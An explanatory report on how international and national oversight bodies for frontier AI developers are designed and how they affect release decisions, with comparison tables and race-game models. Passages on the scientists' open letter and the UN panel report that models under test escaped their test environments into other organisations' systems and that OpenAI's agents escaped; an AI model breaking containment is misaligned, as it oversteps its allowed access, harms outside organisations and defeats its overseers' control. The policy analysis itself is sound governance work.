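# International oversight bodies for frontier AI developers: how their design affects risk-taking

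## Who oversees frontier AI developers now

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and Chinese ones include Z.ai. No international body supervises them. National authorities do, with very unequal powers. Government institutes also test their models, mostly because the developers choose to allow it, and the developers have made promises to one another and to the President of the United States. Whether a single international body would make them more careful depends a good deal on what the existing authorities can already do to them.

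An outside authority would mainly want to influence a developer's release decision, which covers whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model available. "To whom" includes the company's own staff and software agents, because a model can do damage before any customer has used it. Developers also seldom release a model all at once. Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 and announced in June that it would expand access to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

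Risk-taking here means accepting a higher chance of serious harm in return for speed, revenue or capability. A company takes such a risk when it cuts two weeks of testing to launch before a rival, or when it gives its own engineers a new model before monitoring is ready.

Supervision is a different job from rule-making, though the same authority often does both. Rule-makers set requirements for all developers, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting accidents within a set number of days. Supervisors check whether a particular developer meets those requirements and act on what they find. The difference matters because a rule has little effect on a company that nobody inspects, and because one supervisor can apply the same rule much more leniently than another.

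Consolidation means moving the supervision of developers in several countries to one international body. In its weakest form, governments share only standards. They agree on what counts as a dangerous capability and how to measure it, but each still checks its own companies. They can go further and share testing, so that one team's examination of a model counts in every member country. Full consolidation begins when governments share powers, so that a body outside the developer's home country can demand documents, delay a launch or levy a fine. A developer would certainly notice shared powers, though it might hardly notice shared standards.

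### Promises and early access

The leading American developers share one arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Its name follows an executive order of the same day that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows.

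The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord at length. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Each also promises that an internal team, and then an independent external auditor or evaluator, will check that these controls work, and that an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and ensure the company fixes any faults.

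A company that did all this conscientiously would probably be safer, but the accord gives nobody outside the company a way to enforce these steps. It names no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and it leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, two policy researchers writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, add that the signatories have no duty to notify regulators and no reporting deadlines. The text does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Until that happens, a signatory that skipped its outside audit would face no penalty, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the President's displeasure.

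Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Force coordinates agencies. It will also review how they learn of AI-related breaches and other failures and, within 120 days (by about the start of February 2027), recommend what part the federal government should play in oversight, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the published material that gives the Force a role in enforcing the accord, and noted that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to the precedent of finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry.

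The federal government has a way to examine models before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told several agencies to design a framework under which a developer may submit a model for evaluation. If the National Security Agency designates it a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer can choose those partners with the government, though Mondaq notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing them.

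All of this is optional. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order may authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House had cancelled the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it overnight. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that the framework would cover. The length of the window was also a compromise. An early draft set it at 90 days and the companies wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026).

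The order's wording would also exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerous in biology, because the agencies set the threshold for a covered model using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.

Broader testing falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it assess early versions of their models before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tests by agreement, and no British statute lets it demand a model or block a release. Lee and Hedlin put CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, about a sixth of the British institute's nearly $90 million. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according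 to the Stanford AI Index count they cite. Even a well-funded institute sees only what a developer agrees to show it.

### Where the law binds

No US federal law or regulation requires a developer to report a safety incident or a dangerous capability to the government, and bills that would have done so have stalled in Congress, Lee and Hedlin write. Some states have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovery, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours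 if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours.

These laws give officials access to more information than the federal government can require, but no power to stop anything developers do. The penalties are also small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company at the law's revenue threshold brings in that much in about eighteen hours. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

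The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class that a model enters by presumption once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Act as adopted gives it a sequence of powers:

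- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from the provider.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access up to and including the source code.
- Under Article 93 it can require the provider to comply or to mitigate a risk, and can have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. It may first open a "structured dialogue" and turn whatever the company offers there into a binding commitment.
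- Under Article 101 it can fine a provider that breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a required measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. That is far heavier than California's penalty, but a developer might still pay it if it expected a month's lead over its rivals to be worth more. A more basic limit is that the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold, but not to get approval before launch, so the Commission will usually be using its power to withdraw a model after people have started using it. Withdrawal achieves little for an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.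 The Commission's authority also covers only the European market, so a company can launch in America first or leave Europe out.

### China's divided authorities

The Chinese government has broad formal authority over technology companies. Under 2023 rules, a firm that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). This gives officials a check before launch, which the US government has expressly refused to create. However, the assessment deals mainly with content and with services inside China.

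Delo describes a separation in China between the power to address the dangers people fear from frontier models and the knowledge needed to assess them. China has no specialised central authority for AI safety. Oversight is divided among the CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the Ministry of Science and Technology and other agencies, some of which lack the technical capacity to judge an advanced model. Many of the people who could judge one work in private research institutes, which have no right to demand access from a company, read its internal logs or compel changes.

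The government has sent CAC and NDRC officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss whether to limit the release of the most advanced models. Z.ai and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI are drafting a scheme that would sort models into a green zone (safe to publish in full), a yellow zone (staged release, with access for vetted researchers) and a red zone (no release until a review is complete). Lee and Hedlin's account is commentary, not an official inventory, and Chinese practice may be stricter or looser than it appears from outside. Still, their account suggests that a government needs more than formal authority over a company to supervise it well.

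### The powers compared

| Authority | Power to see | Power to delay | Power to block | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditor or evaluator working with the company; no duty to inform the government | None | None | None |
| US federal government (Order 14409 and CAISI) | Models that developers choose to submit | Up to 30 days, if the developer takes part | None; the order rules out licensing | None specific to frontier models |
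| California | Published frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers choose to submit | None | None | None |
| European Commission | Documents, evaluations and source code, on demand | No waiting period before launch | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, within the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
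| Chinese authorities | Broad in law, limited by expertise | Yes, for public services in China | Yes, for public services in China | Yes, under general laws |

Many authorities can get information about frontier models, but outside Europe, China and a few American states they need the developer's consent. The EU and China can also block models, but only from their own markets. The most important developers are in the United States, where the federal government can neither require a developer to hand over a model nor block its release. No authority in the table has an explicit power to stop an American developer from using a new model internally. Geo News reported that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, welcomed the June order and then called for the government to have the power to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.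 The government still does not have that power.

### Washington and Beijing

Any body that covered the whole frontier would need both the United States and China, and the two governments have only begun to talk. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and on 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

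Bessent described the plan more fully in early November, saying he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state agency. That would be a modest step towards shared standards, the weakest degree of consolidation. Trump has shown no interest in the stronger ones. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he told reporters after the September summit that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up".

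VOA, citing a Reuters report, said that the notification channel was still not working in mid-November and that contact so far had relied largely on senior officials speaking directly to one another. The same article describes a declaration that the United States had just signed with nine partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan and India. The declaration covers the security of AI supply chains, including smuggling and theft, but not what developers release.

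Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the meeting seems to have changed little. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. According to the Chinese readout, both sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI. But the leaders announced no major breakthrough, and the American government had not yet released its own account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing was threatening countermeasures.

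Even a working channel between the American and Chinese governments could carry only what those governments know. Lee and Hedlin observe that the leading companies in both countries do not currently supply the information such a channel would need. An American official who learned of a serious incident from the newspapers, for example, could tell Beijing little that was not already public.

An international body could adopt any of these arrangements. With the US government's present powers, it would receive models from willing developers a few weeks before release but could do nothing about developers that refused. With the European Commission's powers, extended to every large market, it could inspect a model, order it withdrawn from sale and fine a company eleven days' revenue for refusing to comply. It is unclear which of these powers a single body would actually hold, and whether they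 would change how developers behave.

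## International bodies proposed for AI

Academics, governments and the developers themselves have proposed dozens of international bodies for AI. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, counted 49 proposals and sorted them into seven kinds, including scientific panels, forums for agreeing norms, enforcers of standards and joint research projects. More have appeared since. Many of these bodies would have nothing to do with a release decision. A developer facing one that did would want to know seven things about it:

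- Does it supervise companies, or the governments that oversee them?
- What triggers a review: a large training run, a planned release, an accident?
- What can it see?
- Can it block a release?
- Who votes?
- Who pays?
- What happens to countries that stay out?

The list includes votes and money because a supervisor may go easy on whoever appoints or funds it. Maas and Villalobos add that the founders would have to decide whether one body should both promote and restrain AI, how far to centralise, whether an informal club of governments would be enough at first, whether decisions need consensus or only a majority, and how to update the body's mandate as the technology changes.

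### An inspectorate backed by chip controls

People most often compare proposed international AI bodies to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards for civilian nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that they are followed. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) works out what an equivalent for AI would do.

His design starts with national regulators. A developer would tell its own government before training a model with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European Union's threshold. Later, developers might have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval before training. Government institutes or other independent testers would then test the model. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, more safeguards or further training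 before authorising release.

An International AI Agency would sit above these regulators. It would write common standards, check that countries and companies followed them, and help members share in the technology's benefits. It would start with the cheapest check, comparing what a company published with what it had promised to publish. Remote monitoring could follow, using cryptographic methods that show whether chips are in use without revealing what they are computing. Visits to data centres would come last.

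The agency could not veto a release. Its leverage would come from a second agreement, based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield argues that few countries could withstand such a ban. Chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile, and many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries. By comparison, each type of equipment on the nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

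The threat to withhold chips or chip-making machines would be weakest against the United States, which has the most important developers. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle carry it out against an American government that let its companies cut corners, but they seem unlikely to do so. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China. Chinese developers already face export controls, so the agreement would mainly offer them a way to get chips again.

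Belfield also answers the objection that inspectors can visit a reactor but not a piece of software. He concedes that a finished model is intangible, but says that training one takes huge, expensive and visible facilities. This is a good reply about training, but it helps less with release, since someone can copy a finished model to another computer without buying any controlled chips. The scheme also assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous computing power, and Belfield says it would be much less attractive if better algorithms changed that.

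### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's AI rules met an international standard and whether its regulator enforced them. The closest precedents are the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering. Belfield considers the difference between this body and his own proposed agency to be one of degree, because either could adopt some of the other's methods.

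Certification would matter because other countries could refuse to import goods made with an uncertified country's AI anywhere in their supply chains, and refuse to sell that country chips. The import rule is a market-access condition, which allows a product to be sold only if its maker or its home country meets a standard. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a similar body that would bring national safety authorities together and have countries adopt minimum measures, such as registering models. Market access could again depend on compliance.

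A developer in a certified country would notice only what its own regulator did. A government that feared losing its certificate might well regulate more strictly. But the penalty would fall on every exporter in the country, while only one company would gain from a hasty launch. A reckless developer could also count on other governments hesitating to impose such a broad penalty over a single model.

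### Limits on training

Many of the proposed treaties would apply before a developer had a model to release. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model trained with more than a set number of computing operations. The proposed thresholds differ widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed 10²¹, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Trager and co-authors 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2×10²¹ operations and GPT-4 about 2×10²⁵. The strictest threshold would therefore have covered GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, while the loosest is half of what GPT-4 used. Any threshold would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

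Scholefield and colleagues propose their own Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above the threshold, a developer would have to undergo audits of its models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. The developer could continue its work unless the network found the risks unacceptable and chose to pause development. This would give outsiders direct power over a company at an early stage, because they could stop it from finishing a model and therefore from releasing it.

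The institutes would have to recognise unacceptable risks, which is difficult with present tests. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score considerably, and that the British institute itself has said such evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Righetti's argument that a model is probably not much help in making a biological weapon if it cannot answer hard biology questions, but is not necessarily dangerous if it can.

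The founders of any such body would therefore have to make an eighth choice, about who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and suggests designing trials that would convince policymakers and the public. Miotti and Wasil would require the developer to show that the model is safe. When the tests are inconclusive, as they often will be, the developer could release the model under the first rule but not under the second. I expect this choice to affect more releases than the exact computing threshold does.

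Some proposals would bar companies from training the most powerful models. Only a joint international laboratory could train models above a second threshold. Bilge would set that threshold at 10²³ operations and Miotti and Wasil at 10²⁴, while Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors would define it by level of risk. Bilge would also prohibit all training above 2.5×10²⁵ operations, barely more than GPT-4 used. In Belfield's variant, the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs through a public-private partnership at shared, heavily secured sites.

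A joint laboratory would change release decisions more than any supervisor could, because its member governments would make the decisions. No member company would need to launch early to beat another. But the laboratory would both build the model and judge whether it was safe, so it would need an outside check.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most far-reaching proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is a non-profit that has long warned that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The agreement would halt dangerous advances in capability until development could proceed without such risks, but people could still use today's safe applications. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs,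 track chips and check how they are used to catch cheating. Release review would matter little under this agreement, because members would not train the models that most needed it.

A looser call for prohibitions came in September 2025. Its signatories asked for a clear list of banned uses and behaviours, verification methods that auditors could check, and an independent body to oversee both, Gizmodo reported. They gave examples of what to ban but left the list to governments, and most of the disagreement would be over what to include.

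### What the developers want

OpenAI has backed an international body several times in 2026, but a different one each time. In February its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "something like the IAEA". Hours later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described a much weaker arrangement to the Hindustan Times, in *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*. National safety institutes, acting as advisory bodies, would form a network and gradually agree on standards among democratic countries.

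By May, Lehane wanted China to join as well. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* reports that he supported an American-led organisation resembling the IAEA, which could grow out of links between CAISI (the American testing office) and institutes in other countries. It was unclear whether the Trump administration would accept Chinese participation.

In July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as saying it could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and calls enforcement the open question. In September, OpenAI recommended setting standards through CAISI and agreeing on how to classify and report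 incidents, both in testing and after deployment, according to Curi's *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (2026).

None of these accounts gives the body the power to enter a data centre or stop a launch. Its main inducement, access to the technology, would appeal to countries without their own frontier developers but would do little to restrain China, which has several, or OpenAI, which already has the technology.

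Two of OpenAI's rivals want stricter oversight, but by an American body. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposes an industry-funded standards body. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with statutory power to block releases. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also want a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous.

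An American body could regulate foreign models by requiring Chinese or French developers that wanted American customers to pass the same tests as OpenAI. That would work quite well for models that people rent over the internet, but badly for open-weight models, because Americans could download a copy that the developer had never offered for sale in the United States.

Amodei's agency would also need an act of Congress, and the President currently opposes even a licensing requirement. Smaller companies worry about who would write the tests. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected when Amodei asked the government to relax antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes him accusing a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them".

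### Containment standards and a stability board

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking for a narrower kind of body. That summer, models under test had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents. New frontier models would initially run under independent oversight on computers with no connection to outside networks. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* adds that developers would report every containment failure, and that the reports would eventually become public.

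This proposal would cover models that a company is still testing and using internally, over which existing authorities have little control. But a registry records failures after they happen, and press accounts of the letter mention no power to halt a test or a launch. If it has no such power, the body would have to rely on its standards and on developers' fear of bad publicity.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents were mostly engineering failures, and the letter partly supports this view. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes it as describing some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". LeCun's diagnosis is a fair reason to doubt predictions of catastrophe, but a weak reason to oppose containment standards, since such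 standards are good at correcting careless engineering.

Canada's government has been promoting a broader "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has said the new board would evaluate models before release. BetaKit describes it as regulating release too. That would take far more power than the Financial Stability Board has, since it can only make recommendations. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Solomon called the matter urgent but would not say whether the board was definitely going ahead.

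Canada and 19 other countries jointly called for stronger oversight of AI during the UN General Assembly in September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* describes a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for an international agency, independent evaluations and mandatory risk assessments before release. Unless somebody can reject a mandatory assessment, a developer could complete it, find a serious risk and launch anyway.

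### The designs compared

| Proposal | Who is supervised | What triggers review | What the body sees | Power to block a release | Votes and money | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency and chip agreement | Countries and large data centres | Training above about 10²⁶ operations | Company documents, signals of chip use, later site visits | Left to national regulators | Open | Lose access to advanced chips |
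| Certification of countries | Governments | Assessment of national rules | National rules and their enforcement | None | Member governments decide | Face import bans and chip controls |
| Conditional treaty | Developers | Training above a threshold | Models, security and governance, through audits | Can pause development | National institutes decide on pauses | Not bound |
| Ban on superintelligence | Developers, chip owners and researchers | Size of training run or type of research | Location and use of chips | Prohibits the training itself | Led by the US and China | Not bound, but members could withhold chips |
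| Joint laboratory | Developers, which must stay below a limit | Training above a threshold or risk level | Everything, as the developer | Makes the decision itself | Member governments decide | Not bound |
| OpenAI's US-led forum | Participating countries and companies | Open, apart from incidents | Institutes' tests and incident reports | None stated | US leads; funding open | Lose access to shared technology |
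| Hassabis's standards body | Frontier developers | Planned release | Models, through outside testing | Can restrict access to dangerous models | Industry pays | Reached through the US market |
| Amodei's federal agency | Frontier developers | Planned release | Models, through outside testing | Yes | US government decides | Reached through the US market |
| Scientists' containment body | Developers and testers of cyber-capable models | Containment failure | Incident reports | None stated | Open | Open |
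| Canada's stability board | Frontier developers | Planned release | Models, through evaluation | Accounts differ | Open | Open |

Four of the choices directly affect what a developer must do before releasing a particular model: what triggers the body's involvement, what the body can see, whether it can block a launch, and who has the burden of proof. The trigger largely determines how useful the power to block a launch is. An agency that first sees a model just before its public launch may find that the company's engineers have already been using it for months.

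An international body's membership, voting rules, funding and treatment of outsiders affect developers mainly by changing what their own governments do. These features determine which countries join, how strict the common standard is and what a government loses by ignoring it. Industry funding is a partial exception because it connects companies directly to their supervisor.

Even the direct powers depend on the developer's home government more than the table suggests. On 11 October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, CNA reported. While the block lasted, even developers willing to give the institute early access could not do so. A home government could similarly block an international body that had a formal right to inspect.

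*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for AI developers to give an outsider a veto without waiting for governments. It notes that independent evaluators can currently inspect models and give warnings but cannot stop anything. Under the proposal, a developer would first publish who inside the company can halt a model, then sign a contract giving an outsider the same power. Legislation would follow. The paper examines fifty older mechanisms of control and finds that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. However, a contract would bind only the companies that signed it, and those most in need of a veto would be the least likely to sign.

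### Norms at the UN, technical rules elsewhere

Some people think the United Nations should help countries agree on what is unacceptable and leave tests, thresholds and inspections to a smaller body. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, so a norm agreed there has a legitimacy that a club of rich countries cannot supply. But such a broad membership is poorly suited to deciding how to test a model for hacking ability, because models change every few months and most members have no frontier developer.

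The Carnegie Endowment (2024) made a version of this argument about scientific assessment. It recommended a UN process that would cover a wide range of AI issues, perhaps over several years, and build political support for its conclusions. It also recommended a separate body, led by independent scientists, that would report annually on the risks of advanced AI. It warned that a purely technical process inside the UN could dilute the findings on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. Much the same reasoning applies to regulation, where governments would have even more reason to bargain over the wording.

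Informal standards can influence behaviour without inspectors. Maas and Villalobos point out that they can do so while negotiations over a stricter regime are stalled, and can help those negotiations start. They also note that smaller groups such as the G7 often move faster because their members already agree on more. The UN, by contrast, is constrained by internal divisions. A former chief of staff at the OECD complains in IPS Journal that the Security Council's mandate for peace and security kept its September meeting on AI from discussing wider harms, and that members worried about intruding on other UN agencies.

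The UN can work faster than this argument implies. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the escape of OpenAI's agents on 21 September 2026, about two months after the company's July audit uncovered the problem. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

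However, the panel could not make OpenAI change anything. Under the proposed division of labour, a smaller technical body would enforce changes, which it could hardly do without the United States as a member. A UN norm might make it more embarrassing for the American government to stay out, but would not compel it to join.

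## Why developers take risks with releases

A developer that has just finished training a model can release it or keep testing it. Another month of testing might reveal that the model will help someone break into a bank, and would give engineers time to fix the problem. But the company earns nothing from the model during that month, and a rival may launch a similar one and take the customers.

The company also suffers only part of the harm from a mistake. If criminals use its model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. This is external harm, meaning harm to people the company does not consider when deciding whether to release a model. Because of external harm, even a company without rivals would probably test less than the public would want. Separately, a company with rivals may release a model when it would rather wait, because it expects them to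 release theirs.

### Two developers

Suppose two developers have similar models and each must decide whether to release now or wait. The table shows what a developer earns, in millions of dollars, after subtracting the accident costs it expects to pay.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases | 90 | 50 |
| Developer waits | 80 | 30 |

If the rival waits, releasing earns 90 and waiting earns 80. If the rival releases, releasing earns 50 and waiting earns 30. Releasing is therefore better for each developer, whatever the other does. Both release and earn 50, although both would have earned 80 if they had both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither developer is reckless or misjudges the danger, because the figures already include expected losses from accidents. A mutual promise to wait would not solve it, because each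 developer could gain 10 by breaking the promise.

A supervisor could change the outcome by penalising early release. The effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine of 100 with a one-in-four chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 25. If both developers face it, releasing earns only 65 when the rival waits and 25 when the rival releases, so waiting is better in both cases. Any expected penalty above 20 makes waiting the better choice, because 20 is the most a developer can gain by releasing instead. An expected penalty below 10 costs the developers money but does not change their decisions.

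When the expected penalty is between 10 and 20, a developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With a penalty of 15, releasing earns 75 if the rival waits, compared with 80 for waiting, and 35 if the rival releases, compared with 30 for waiting. Each company does best by matching the other, so once both are waiting or both are releasing, neither has a reason to change. A developer facing this penalty should wait if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to wait. With an expected penalty of 12, it needs to be at least 80% sure. A supervisor that could reliably tell each company that the other was still testing might therefore achieve as much as one that raised the fine.

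Penalizing only one developer works badly. If the first developer faces an expected penalty of 25 and its rival faces none, the first waits, but the rival still releases and now earns 90. The first developer earns 30, which is 20 less than when both were racing. With a penalty of 15, both developers still release, because the first would rather pay the penalty than wait while its rival releases. This is the basic reason to worry about developers outside an international body.

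The example's result depends on the payoffs, and nobody knows the real ones. If a company that released first could earn only 75, perhaps because customers distrusted a hasty launch, neither of two waiting developers would have a reason to release early, even without a penalty. Real companies also compete repeatedly, so one that waits can retaliate next time if its rival releases early. A supervisor would need to know roughly what an early launch is worth to judge whether a given fine was large enough.

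### A race to be first

The pressure to release could be much stronger if the first company to build a very powerful AI won nearly everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

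A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster, while at 0 it does not mind who wins. The model's solution is an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

What teams know about capability has a surprising effect on the chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2, meaning that teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the advantage a team gets from abandoning safety altogether.

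| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities may already be ahead, and cutting corners would then only endanger a win it would have had anyway, whereas a team that knows it is weak has less to lose. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to cut enough corners to stay ahead of the second team, so its safety level depends on the size of its lead. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

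When capability matters little and enmity between teams is low, disaster can be more likely if teams know only their own capability than if they know everyone's. With two teams and both µ (the importance of capability) and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

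Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that real teams knew almost nothing about where they stood in the race, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true of companies that publish test scores with every model. An international body that tested every frontier model would learn exactly how close the race was, and the 2013 paper's analysis gives it a reason not to tell the competitors. Keeping everything secret would also be a mistake, because in the two-developer example a company was more willing to wait when it knew that its rival was waiting. The safest arrangement may be for the body to confirm what precautions each developer is taking while saying as little as possible about how capable its unreleased models are. This would be difficult, since confirming a long delay for safety testing would hint that a model is powerful.

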